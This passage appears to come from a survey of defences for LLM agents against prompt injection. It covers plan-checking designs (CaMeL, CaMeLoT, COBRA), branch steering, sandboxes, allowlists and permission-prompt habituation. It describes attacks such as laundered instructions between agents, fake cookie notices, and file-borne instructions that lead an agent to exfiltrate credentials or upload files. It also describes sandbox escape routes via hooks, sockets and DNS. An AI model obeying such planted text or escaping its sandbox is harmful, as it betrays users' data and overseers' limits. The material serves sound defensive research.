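Baya's planner can call only the operations in its interface and has no access to the site to look for others, so revising the program can't make up for a missing operation. In the billing example, an error report could show that `/v1/invoices` had gone, but all three repairs would fail if nobody had added `/v2/invoices/search` to the interface. Letting an agent explore the site and add operations itself would bring back the original problem, because text planted on the site could influence what is later treated as trusted. Chow and colleagues suggest exploring the site separately, from an account with few privileges, and testing and reviewing each new operation before Baya may use it.

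A hand-written description of a site must also be accurate. On the code-hosting site GitLab, Chow and colleagues compared Baya with Untrusted Content Masking, a reactive agent whose planner doesn't receive the parts of a page that site-specific rules mark as untrusted. Both resisted every attack, and Baya completed 92.9% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 75.3% for the masking agent. But Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, notes that mislabelling one page element raised the masking agent's attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

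Chow and colleagues still recommend reactive agents for sites that change often, for exploratory tasks and for work that spans many sites. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly recommends planning fully in advance for highly structured sites and planning step by step for sites that are dynamic or only partly visible. No fixed plan works when a user asks the agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that two-model designs have no solution when untrusted data specify the actions.

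### Checking the plan before it runs

Software can inspect a complete plan before any of it runs, whereas CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call. Suppose a company's security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the planner leaves that step out. CaMeL would not detect the omission until the program tried to disconnect the computer, at the end of a long investigation.

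Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to find such faults at the start. It translates the program into a finite set of states and transitions, and records which tools the program has called at each point and which values come from untrusted sources. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a system, then tests the plan against rules in temporal logic. One rule requires that the agent resolve every incident ticket it opens or pass it on to specialists:

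**AG**(create_ticket ⇒ **AF**(resolve ∨ escalate))

**AG** means "at every point on every path", and **AF** means "eventually, on every path". Ray's gate can't enforce this kind of rule because it has no information about later steps. CaMeLoT has the rest of the program, so it can establish that every path includes a call that closes the ticket, but not that the call will succeed.

When a plan breaks a rule, the model checker produces a path that shows how, and the planner uses it to write a better plan. In the program that messages Bob, the path would show an address from the quarantined model reaching `send_direct_message`. The agent hasn't read any messages at this stage, so no injection can influence the revision. For the same reason, the revision can't account for anything the agent hasn't yet discovered.

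CaMeLoT assumes that any branch may be taken and any loop may run any number of times, so, like the eBPF verifier, it rejects some safe programs. It could express 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that emerge only during the task. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost no plan repair. Both systems let the agent complete 42 tasks, and both blocked 17. In another 22, the plan passed both sets of checks but didn't do what the user had asked.

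To catch plans of that last kind, CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the request itself. A language model picks the required actions from a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code turns them into formulas. In 85 of the 97 tasks, the actions it picked that change something exactly matched those in the known solution.

### When agents call other agents

Many systems divide a task among agents, with an orchestrator that calls the others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can lose control-flow integrity even if CaMeL protects every agent in it. They asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. In the applicant database, they planted an instruction to email the details to an outside address.

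The database agent fetched the records and the orchestrator had them summarised, and neither agent's plan changed. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can arise in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass one tool's result to another.

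The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into two parts. The first is a message containing instructions, which the interpreter blocks if it depends on the output of any tool. The second is everything else, passed as variables with their labels attached, which the receiving planner can use but can't read. In the example, the notification agent would receive an instruction to send the attached content to Julie, and its program would be the same whatever the content was.

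Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested five models on 949 attack cases each. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. They used no policies on data, so these figures mainly measure whether attacks could add actions. The implementation also inherits the flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's label tracking, so a message could still depend on untrusted data without the interpreter detecting it.

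On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures under either form of CaMeL occurred because the planner had fixed its plan before any data arrived. Sometimes the result of one call showed that the task needed another call, which the program didn't contain. In other runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period, and the orchestrator's program used the wrong data.

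## Plans that list possible branches in advance

Some of the maintenance agents went wrong because their programs had no instructions for a machine with missing data. A planner can prepare for such cases by writing branches that specify what the agent should do in each situation it might meet.

### Screens the planner has not seen

Agents that operate a graphical interface need many more branches than agents with named tools, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, is to "browse the natural products database". The planner can't tell from the request whether a browser is open, which website it is showing, or whether a cookie notice covers the page. An ordinary agent would look at a screenshot before each click. A planner that has to finish its plan before anything reads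 the screen must write instructions for all these possibilities.

A task with seven steps, each with three possible outcomes, has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible paths. Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, describe a complete plan as a tree in which each action has one child for every result the agent might observe. For the seven-step task, this tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 729 = 1,093 points at which the agent acts and observes. Because of this exponential growth, Brafman and Shani consider it impossible to write the whole tree in advance for even moderately complex problems. Their own planner makes assumptions about what it can't observe and replans when an observation contradicts them, which a planner isolated from untrusted content can't do.

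Programs avoid much of this growth because paths can merge. Whether the agent dismissed a cookie notice or never saw one, it ends up on the same page and can follow the same instructions. If the three outcomes merge after each of the seven steps, the planner has to write only 7 × 3 = 21 short alternatives, although the agent can still pass through them in 2,187 ways. Loops shorten the plan further, since a few lines can retry a click several times. But paths can't merge if an earlier difference still matters, as when a shopper who has logged in may see a different checkout page from a guest.

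Websites also have fewer kinds of page than pages. In *ActionEngine*, Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore four WebArena sites in advance and record pages by their layout, so that all product pages counted as one state. Each site needed between 57 and 219 states. Using the resulting maps, a planner that wrote each program in one go completed 73.1% of 655 tasks. After the researchers repaired the maps using practice tasks, it completed 91.2%. Claude Code, which used the same model but chose one action at a time, completed 82.7%. ActionEngine isn't a security defence, and the model that builds its maps reads live pages. But its results show that a planner can plan most of these tasks in advance once it has a map of the site.

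About 22 of the roughly 58 remaining failures involved searches, because the planner had to choose the search terms before seeing any results. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "furnture". A reactive agent would notice the empty results and correct the spelling, but a fixed program may stop unless the planner has written a branch for empty results.

### A planner that writes its own fallbacks

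In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL's two-model design to graphical interfaces. The quarantined model is now a vision model that interprets screenshots. The researchers instruct the planner to build its programs from three operations:

1. **Observe.** The program asks the vision model to describe the screen.
2. **Verify.** A model compares the description with a situation the planner predicted, such as "we are on the desktop and not inside a web browser". It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter takes the matching branch.
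3. **Act.** The program asks for the position of a button or field, then clicks or types there.

For the natural products task, GPT-5 wrote a plan with separate branches for a website, the desktop and an empty search page. On the desktop, the agent looks for the browser's icon and, if it can't find one, opens the browser through the system launcher. If the screen matches none of the three cases, the agent tries the address bar anyway. To dismiss a cookie notice, it tries four descriptions of the button, looking for each first in the screenshot and then in the page's list of elements. The planner's standing instructions cover common obstacles such as cookie notices and failed clicks, so it doesn't have to invent all of this for each task.

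Foerster and colleagues compared these plans with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, and with OSWorld plans written without the special instructions:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | OSWorld, without instructions | OSWorld, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

The last row counts the `if` statements in a program, not the paths through it. About 24 of the 39.7 depend on a model's output during the task. In sequence, 24 yes-or-no tests would allow 2²⁴ routes, or about 17 million, although nesting them reduces the number. No one could review every route, so any further protection has to apply to the branches themselves. About half of the steps in a plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt.

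The agent completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts when it used plans with fallbacks, but only 11 when the planner worked without the instructions.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but this figure compares their design's results over five attempts with a frontier model's results from one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, completed 109 OSWorld tasks on its own, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. The two-model agent, which used Sonnet 4.5 as the vision model under a separate planner, completed 62 of those tasks (57%) in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The comparison also leaves out any tasks that only the two-model agent could have completed.

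The same caution applies to the reported gain for small models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained to operate screens, completed 60 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can check automatically. With a planner, it completed 77 within three attempts, but only 51 on the first. A benchmark can restore the computer to its original state before each attempt, but a user's agent often can't, because it may already have sent an email or changed a file.

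Performance depended more on the planner than on the vision model. Three very different vision models completed 65% to 68% of the 60 tasks within five attempts. When Foerster and colleagues tested nine planners on a sample of 17 tasks, the best, GPT-5, completed 12 and the worst completed 4. Better planners may therefore recover some of the lost performance without changing the security design.

### Branch steering

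Control-flow integrity stops planted content from adding actions to the plan. But a plan with 40 branches already contains many actions, and an attacker may only need to influence which of them run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a plan may have the agent accept any cookie notice, because many legitimate websites won't work until it does. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice and the vision model misidentifies it as one, the agent clicks on it and lands on the advertiser's website, even though the program runs exactly as the planner wrote it.

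Branch steering is a form of outcome manipulation, and it can also affect agents that never look at a screen. Piet and colleagues describe an agent that must approve a code change if it is valid. Text planted in the code could make the quarantined model report that the change is valid, and the program would then take the approval branch.

The plan still limits what an attacker can do. According to Foerster and colleagues, a single misreading of the screen can send the agent to the wrong website or make the task fail. To divert a bank transfer, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a transfer, an agent that has logged in to the bank, and at least two misreadings that fit together. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something. However, a plan of clicks limits an attacker less than a plan of named operations. Piet and colleagues point out that the vision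 model determines where each planned click lands, so misleading the model can make the agent press the wrong button.

CaMeL would normally restrict such attacks with policies on labelled data, but those policies need tools with fixed meanings. Foerster and colleagues instead tested two checkers. The first compared each proposed click with the page's underlying structure, and the second, a stronger version, added another vision model. They tested each on ten runs with fake cookie notices, using a harder attack for the stronger version. The first checker detected 6 of the 10 attacks and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, while the second detected 5 and raised false alarms on 3.

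### From clicks to requests

Data-flow integrity would prevent branch steering, since untrusted content could no longer determine which branch the agent takes. But taken literally, it would also rule out many useful plans. For example, an agent couldn't follow a plan to buy an item only if it costs at most $50, because the price that determines the branch comes from the seller's page.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that enforces a more permissive version of this approach. Untrusted content may select a branch or fill in a value, but only within constraints that the planner attached to the branch before the task began. An attacker can still influence the agent within those constraints, so looser constraints give weaker protection.

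COBRA constrains the requests that the browser sends, an approach it takes from *ceLLMate* by Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025). They found that rules on browser actions were easy to get around. An agent barred from opening the website Hacker News directly could still reach it by clicking on a search engine result. But whichever route the agent takes, the browser has to send a request to the website's server, and such requests have stable meanings. On GitLab, for example, submitting data to the address for SSH keys adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button triggered the request. Meng and colleagues propose that website owners publish an "agent sitemap", a list of the requests their site accepts and what each one does.

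Suppose a user asks a COBRA agent to comment on a GitLab issue:

1. **Approving descriptions.** The user approves a sitemap for GitLab. COBRA stores a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so if anyone changes the sitemap, the user has to approve it again. Descriptions of tools need the same approval.
2. **Planning.** The planner writes a branching program from the request and the approved descriptions. If a security-critical value is missing, such as the recipient of a payment, COBRA asks the user for it before the plan becomes final.
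3. **Adding constraints.** Ordinary code identifies the program's branches, and the planner then specifies which sites, operations and values each branch may use. For this task, the planner permits reading issues and posting a comment.
4. **Running the program.** The vision model reports what is on the screen in a fixed format, such as a number or a date, or reports that it can't find the information. The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch and activates that branch's constraints. Nested branches inherit the constraints of the branches around them, and permissions expire when the agent leaves a branch.
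5. **Checking requests.** A proxy, a program that the browser's web traffic passes through, compares each request with the active constraints. If an injection makes the agent try to add a deploy key, which would give someone else access to the code, the proxy blocks the request because the plan permits only the two operations above.

The proxy can also check values. If a branch permits a payment of $40, the proxy blocks a request to pay $80. A second proxy applies the same constraints to tool calls, so an attacker can't avoid them by moving an action from the browser to a tool.

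The planner may still overlook a screen or a way of doing the task, so COBRA can generate five plans and merge them into one program with alternative routes. Each plan starts from a different strategy, such as using tools wherever possible, following the usual menus, or first checking whether the task is feasible. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld that adds tools. The merged plans completed 105 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 78 for single plans. Merging preserves control-flow integrity because COBRA writes and combines all five plans before the agent reads any untrusted content.

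### STEER-Bench

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to measure branch steering and test each part of COBRA. Its 101 tasks range from bank transfers to changes in medication doses. Some tasks have several versions, so there are 199 attack cases and 138 harmless ones. The researchers could run the two simpler agents on only 74 of the attack cases, because the others involve tools or approvals that those agents lack.

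| System | Attack cases | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 74 | 94.4% |
| Two-model design | 74 | 89.5% |
| COBRA with the relevant protection switched off | 199 | 87.6% |
| Complete COBRA | 199 | 0% |

The high rate for the two-model design shows that control-flow integrity does little against this kind of attack. The third row shows that COBRA's protections, rather than the models' own resistance, stopped most of the attacks.

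The 0% measures how well COBRA enforces its constraints. Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful when a harmful action that violates the active constraints gets past the proxies. If a planner allowed payments to any account, a diverted payment would violate no constraint and so would not count as a successful attack. The result therefore gives less assurance that a planner will always choose the right constraints for a new task.

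COBRA retained 97% of the two-model design's benign utility. It falsely blocked an action in 4 of the 138 harmless cases, all in the tests of changing or nested constraints. Adding constraints to a branching plan therefore reduces utility only slightly on these tasks, but the comparison does not measure what agents lose by planning in advance.

The tests on OSWorld-MCP give a better idea of that loss. With up to five attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of the tasks as a reactive agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Kimi K2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. The effect varied greatly between programs. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 35 of 47 tasks to 14 in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, but rose from 14 of 23 to 18 in the code editor VS Code. UI-TARS rose from 23.5% to 36.8% with COBRA, but GPT-5 did the planning in that setup.

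None of the websites in the OSWorld-MCP tasks had an approved sitemap, so COBRA restricted which sites the agent could contact but not what it could do on them. Zingrillo and colleagues haven't measured how many of these tasks an agent could complete with approved sitemaps in place.

### Requests the proxy cannot judge

Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA on 1,312 attacks from four published benchmarks: OS-Harm, which covers desktop computers; WASP, which covers websites; and MCPTox and MCPSecBench, which cover tool servers. COBRA blocked all 1,259 attacks within its threat model. The other 53 fell outside it for different reasons:

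| Benchmark | Attacks | Outside the threat model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 30 | The action doesn't use a web request; some attacks use an email protocol, for example. |
| WASP | 21 | 2 | The harm depends on the meaning of text in a permitted request. |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 13 | A compromised server does something harmful in response to a normal call. |
| MCPSecBench | 17 | 8 | Most of the attacks target the software and connections around the agent. |

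The fixed plan still stopped the 30 attacks from OS-Harm, because they required actions that weren't in the plan. The overall proportion of 53 in 1,312 is a poor guide to how often real attacks would fall outside the threat model, since over 90% of the attacks came from MCPTox.

On WASP, COBRA's protection depended heavily on sitemaps. Without them, it blocked the 5 attacks that contacted another website, but all 14 that misused a permitted website succeeded. With sitemaps for GitLab and the forum, it blocked all 19.

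Few websites publish such sitemaps, and writing them by hand is slow. Zingrillo and colleagues therefore built MESA, which explores a website and drafts a sitemap. Its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 26 forum tasks from WebArena (69%) and 18 of 25 website tasks from OSWorld-MCP (72%). If an operation is missing, the planner can't permit it, so the proxy will block it even when the user's task requires it. If a field is missing from a request's description, the proxy can't restrict that field's value. MESA also reads pages that may contain planted text, so the website's owner must review each draft and the user must approve it.

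Even a complete sitemap doesn't help when the important value never appears in a request. Some shops send only item numbers in the checkout request and show the total only on the screen. COBRA then has to rely on the vision model to read the total, and an advertisement or review on the same page could show a false one. The proxy can't enforce the $50 limit in that case.

Branches can make a fixed plan more useful when the planner can foresee the kind of surprise but not its details. For the billing service that had moved its data, a branch for "410 Gone" could let the quarantined model look up the new address but permit requests only to the service's own site. Someone who had tampered with the documentation might still make the agent request the wrong data from the service, but couldn't redirect the request to another site. Such constraints help much less when the coding agent has to fix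 failing tests, because a useful branch would have to permit changes to almost any file in the project.

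## Sandboxes, network limits and permission prompts

For the agent that fixes failing tests, a sandbox sets a coarser limit than a plan. The agent can do nearly anything inside one folder, and the operating system stops it from reaching anything outside that folder. Sandboxes are much older than agents. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) gives the example of running a game from an unknown developer.

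The operating system enforces this limit on every program in the sandbox, however it was started, so the limit also covers scripts that a rule on tool calls can't check. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) recommends operating-system controls for this reason.

### Containers, system-call filters and virtual machines

Programs get access to files, memory and the network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Three common mechanisms restrict that access in different ways:

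| Mechanism | What it restricts | What could let an agent out |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The files, processes and network connections that a program can see | A flaw in the kernel, which the container shares with the host |
| System-call filter | The kinds of request that a program can make to the kernel | A flaw in the calls that remain available |
| Small virtual machine | Everything on the host, except folders and connections that someone adds | A flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine |

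Developers often combine several restrictions. On Linux, the coding tool Cursor uses a filter called seccomp to block unsafe system calls. Haugland (2026) explains in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that a seccomp filter has no easy access to a file's path, so it can't enforce a rule such as "write only in this folder". Cursor therefore adds Landlock, a separate Linux mechanism for restricting file access.

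A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. But virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory, so Cursor's developers rejected them on the Mac. They also rejected containers, which would run only Linux programs, and chose Seatbelt, a macOS mechanism that restricts a command and every process it starts.

The choice also depends on who is using the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a light operating-system sandbox for Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers, and a virtual machine for Cowork, which is for office workers. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside the machine and kept only code execution inside.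 Customers' security teams also complained that the virtual machine kept out the software they use to watch for intruders.

### File and network allowlists

Someone still has to decide which folders and sites the agent may use. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the defaults for shell commands in Claude Code:

- **Writing:** only in the project folder and its subfolders.
- **Reading:** almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them.
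- **Network:** no sites at first. When a command needs a new one, Claude Code asks the user. Traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the name of the site but doesn't decrypt what the command sends.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that without network limits an agent could send out the user's login keys, and that without file limits it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

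In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like ordinary setup work, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. One step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. A network allowlist would have blocked the upload no matter who asked for it, whereas an integrity label would not have helped because the instruction came from the user.

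Not all of these defaults are fail-safe. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a software package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Companies can change this setting, and can also remove the option that lets the agent retry a failed command outside the sandbox with the user's approval.

### NVIDIA's configuration

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory for coding agents. The sandbox must block connections to arbitrary sites, block writes outside the workspace (the project folder), and block writes to configuration files wherever they are. For everything else, NVIDIA proposes four tiers:

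1. The company forbids access to certain critical files, and no user can override this.
2. The agent may read and write in the workspace without asking, except for configuration files.
3. The company permits specific further operations, such as reading one login key that the agent needs to fetch code.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else by default, but the user can approve individual cases.

Suppose an agent has to repair a web shop whose code is in a folder called `shop`. Under NVIDIA's scheme, its requests would fare as follows:

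| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit `shop/cart.py` | Allowed |
| Edit the coding tool's own settings in `shop` | Refused, even if the user would agree |
| Edit `~/.zshrc`, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal | Refused, even if the user would agree |
| Fetch code with the listed login key | Allowed |
| Read the server's log in `/var/log` | The user decides |
| Open a documentation site that isn't on the list | The user decides |

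NVIDIA also recommends keeping passwords and keys out of the sandbox where possible, giving the sandbox its own kernel, and clearing it out regularly so that code and secrets don't pile up.

The scheme requires much less foresight than a plan or a set of rules on tool calls, because nobody has to predict which files in `shop` the agent will edit. It still requires some. NVIDIA concedes that universal lists are hard to define because people use agents for such different work, and it keeps user approval as a fallback for cases nobody anticipated.

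### What the author has to list

Configuration files are easy to overlook because they are ordinary text in the project folder. Some contain "hooks", commands that a coding tool runs at certain moments, such as when the user submits a prompt. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so a sandboxed agent that can edit one can add a command that the tool later runs outside the sandbox.

Cursor's Mac sandbox blocks writes to the settings of the code editor and Git, and to most of Cursor's own settings folder. However, Haugland's published sandbox rules leave the subfolders for rules and skills writable. Skills are instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them. NVIDIA would protect rules and skills files too, because text planted in them can shape the agent's behaviour in every later session. Cursor presumably leaves them writable because users want agents to write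 them.

A permission prompt also fails if the agent acts before the user answers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a project to review it, and a hook in its settings ran as soon as Claude Code started. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading those settings.

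Other programs on the same computer can give an agent an indirect way out of its sandbox. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs alongside Windows. A Linux command in WSL2 can start a Windows program, which would run outside the sandbox, by sending a request through a local socket (a connection between programs on one machine). The sandbox blocks that socket, but it covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic warns that hooks and local tool servers still run directly on the user's computer.

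DNS lookups can also carry secrets out, as the `ping` leak showed. NVIDIA advises sending all lookups to a designated trusted server. This helps only if that server refuses unfamiliar names, because an ordinary server would forward the lookup, and any secret in it, to whoever runs the named domain.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts any service that several sandboxes share, such as a source of software packages, as part of the boundary. Such a service needs the same network limits as the agents and must not carry messages between agents.

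### Harm inside the boundary

Even a complete allowlist doesn't stop an agent from misusing what it permits. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included api.anthropic.com. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

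Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", since it permits everything the site can do. The company fixed this case by having the proxy accept only requests that carry the session's own credentials. That was possible because Anthropic runs the service and could tell one account from another. For a site such as github.com, where anyone can create a place to receive files, Anthropic warns users that a broad permission is risky.

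An agent can use the right account and still take the wrong action. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking. The agent was restricted in which address it could call, but not in whose reservations it could change there. A sandbox that checks only destinations can't express that second limit, but COBRA's constraints on individual web requests could, given a description of the gym's site.

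The same is true of files, since an agent allowed to edit `shop/cart.py` can also break it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond what the user intended.

### The objection from capable models

A sandbox works only if the agent can't break it, and many people doubt that sandboxes will stay secure as models improve. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) endorses a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent skilled in hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agents that compromised Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

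*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that designers had applied the principles incompletely, so such failures don't show that containment itself is ineffective. It adds that explicit policies have advantages over relying on a model's good behaviour. People can explain each decision by pointing to a rule, and engineers can check the rules and the enforcing software against a specification. Tightening a policy also keeps every existing prohibition in place, provided that the enforcement still works, because the new policy permits only actions that the old one permitted.

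There is good evidence that many current agents don't apply the principles. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four popular general-purpose agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, which an operating system would never do. Pirch and colleagues think established techniques would fix many of the flaws, but they consider some of the agents' abilities insecure by design.

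Anthropic's experience also supports the reply. The hypervisor, seccomp and the container software, which engineers have been hardening for years, proved dependable, but the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed.

But the reply is partly true by definition, because any escape counts as a failure of complete mediation. The practical dispute is whether engineers can find every gap before a capable agent does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* admits that such a boundary is hard to build and validate, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Anthropic adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". The reply is therefore most convincing for a small boundary with few connections, which isn't possible for an agent that needs the open web and a dozen company systems.

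### Work that crosses the boundary

The agent that has to find out why a website crashes can read the source code. The error log is outside the workspace, so under NVIDIA's scheme the agent has to ask permission to read it. The log shows that a software package is missing, and if the package comes from a site that isn't on the list, the agent has to ask again. It asks a third time to open a forum where someone has described the same error. Under a strict configuration with no prompts, the sandbox would block these requests, and the agent would have to guess.

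Sandboxes can also block routine work. Haugland reports that many commands need unexpected privileges even for basic steps such as building or testing a program. When Cursor's developers first tried the sandbox on their internal benchmark, agents often repeated a blocked command unchanged. The developers then added the restriction responsible to the error message, sometimes with a suggestion to ask for more permission. Agents then recovered much better, and their scores rose significantly.

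Users can add the log folder or the package site to the allowlist in advance, but they have to know the agent will need it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

A permission prompt postpones that decision until the need arises. When the agent asks to open the forum, the user can consider the address and the reason for the visit, which nobody could have done at the start. In principle this is an excellent way to handle an open-ended task, but it depends on the user reading the prompt.

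### How often people approve

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

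These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that a model would take over most approvals by default. Still, the effect is large, and the command was on the screen with a request for a decision, so nobody had to find it in a long log.

Sandboxing reduces permission prompts. Anthropic measured 84% fewer in internal use. At Cursor, sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and most of the remaining requests were for internet access. The two figures count different things in different products, so they can't be used to compare the sandboxes.

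An 84% reduction would turn 60 prompts into about 10. If real users behaved like the testers, they would go from rejecting about 5% of dangerous commands towards rejecting 17%, and would still approve about five in six. Most of the safety gained from a sandbox must therefore come from the boundary itself rather than from users paying closer attention to the remaining prompts.

### Habituation and standing approvals

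*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews research on permission prompts in other software. This research has found that users attend less to warnings as they are repeated, an effect psychologists call habituation.

A similar drift appears when people review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. The rise persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time, to account for possible improvement in the agents, and the typical submission hadn't become smaller. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation.

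Testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the only cause. Another cause is that prompts show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

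People object when they can assess what they are shown. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must concern style or approach rather than safety, but they show that users don't accept everything by reflex.

Many tools offer to remember a user's answer to a permission prompt so that they don't have to ask again. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half had written standing rules for such commands, and many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in effect allows anything.

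A remembered approval also remains in force after the situation the user judged has changed. Suppose a user reads `fix.py`, finds it harmless and permits `python3 fix.py` from then on. The agent later rewrites the script after reading a stranger's forum post. The command is the same, so the new script runs without a prompt. Similarly, a user who approves a site for a download also permits later uploads to it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents, which also found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

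NVIDIA considers it inadequate to approve an action once and then let it run repeatedly ("allow-once / run-many") if the action breaks the sandbox's isolation. It wants a fresh approval every time. But this means more prompts, and users start to approve them out of habit. NVIDIA tries to keep prompts rare by putting known needs on an allowlist, but open-ended tasks produce needs that aren't on it.

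NVIDIA would not let users approve the most dangerous actions. For example, an agent could not edit its own configuration even with the user's permission, and the user would have to edit the file by hand. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Cowork, because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. Cowork's original design had no component that could grant an exception, so neither a tired user nor a persuasive prompt injection could obtain one.

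## Measured costs on open-ended tasks

Rules fixed in advance hinder an agent more when its tasks often involve situations the rules' author left out. Researchers tested CaMeL, Progent and FIDES on AgentDojo, where such situations rarely arise.

### AgentDojo's predictable tasks

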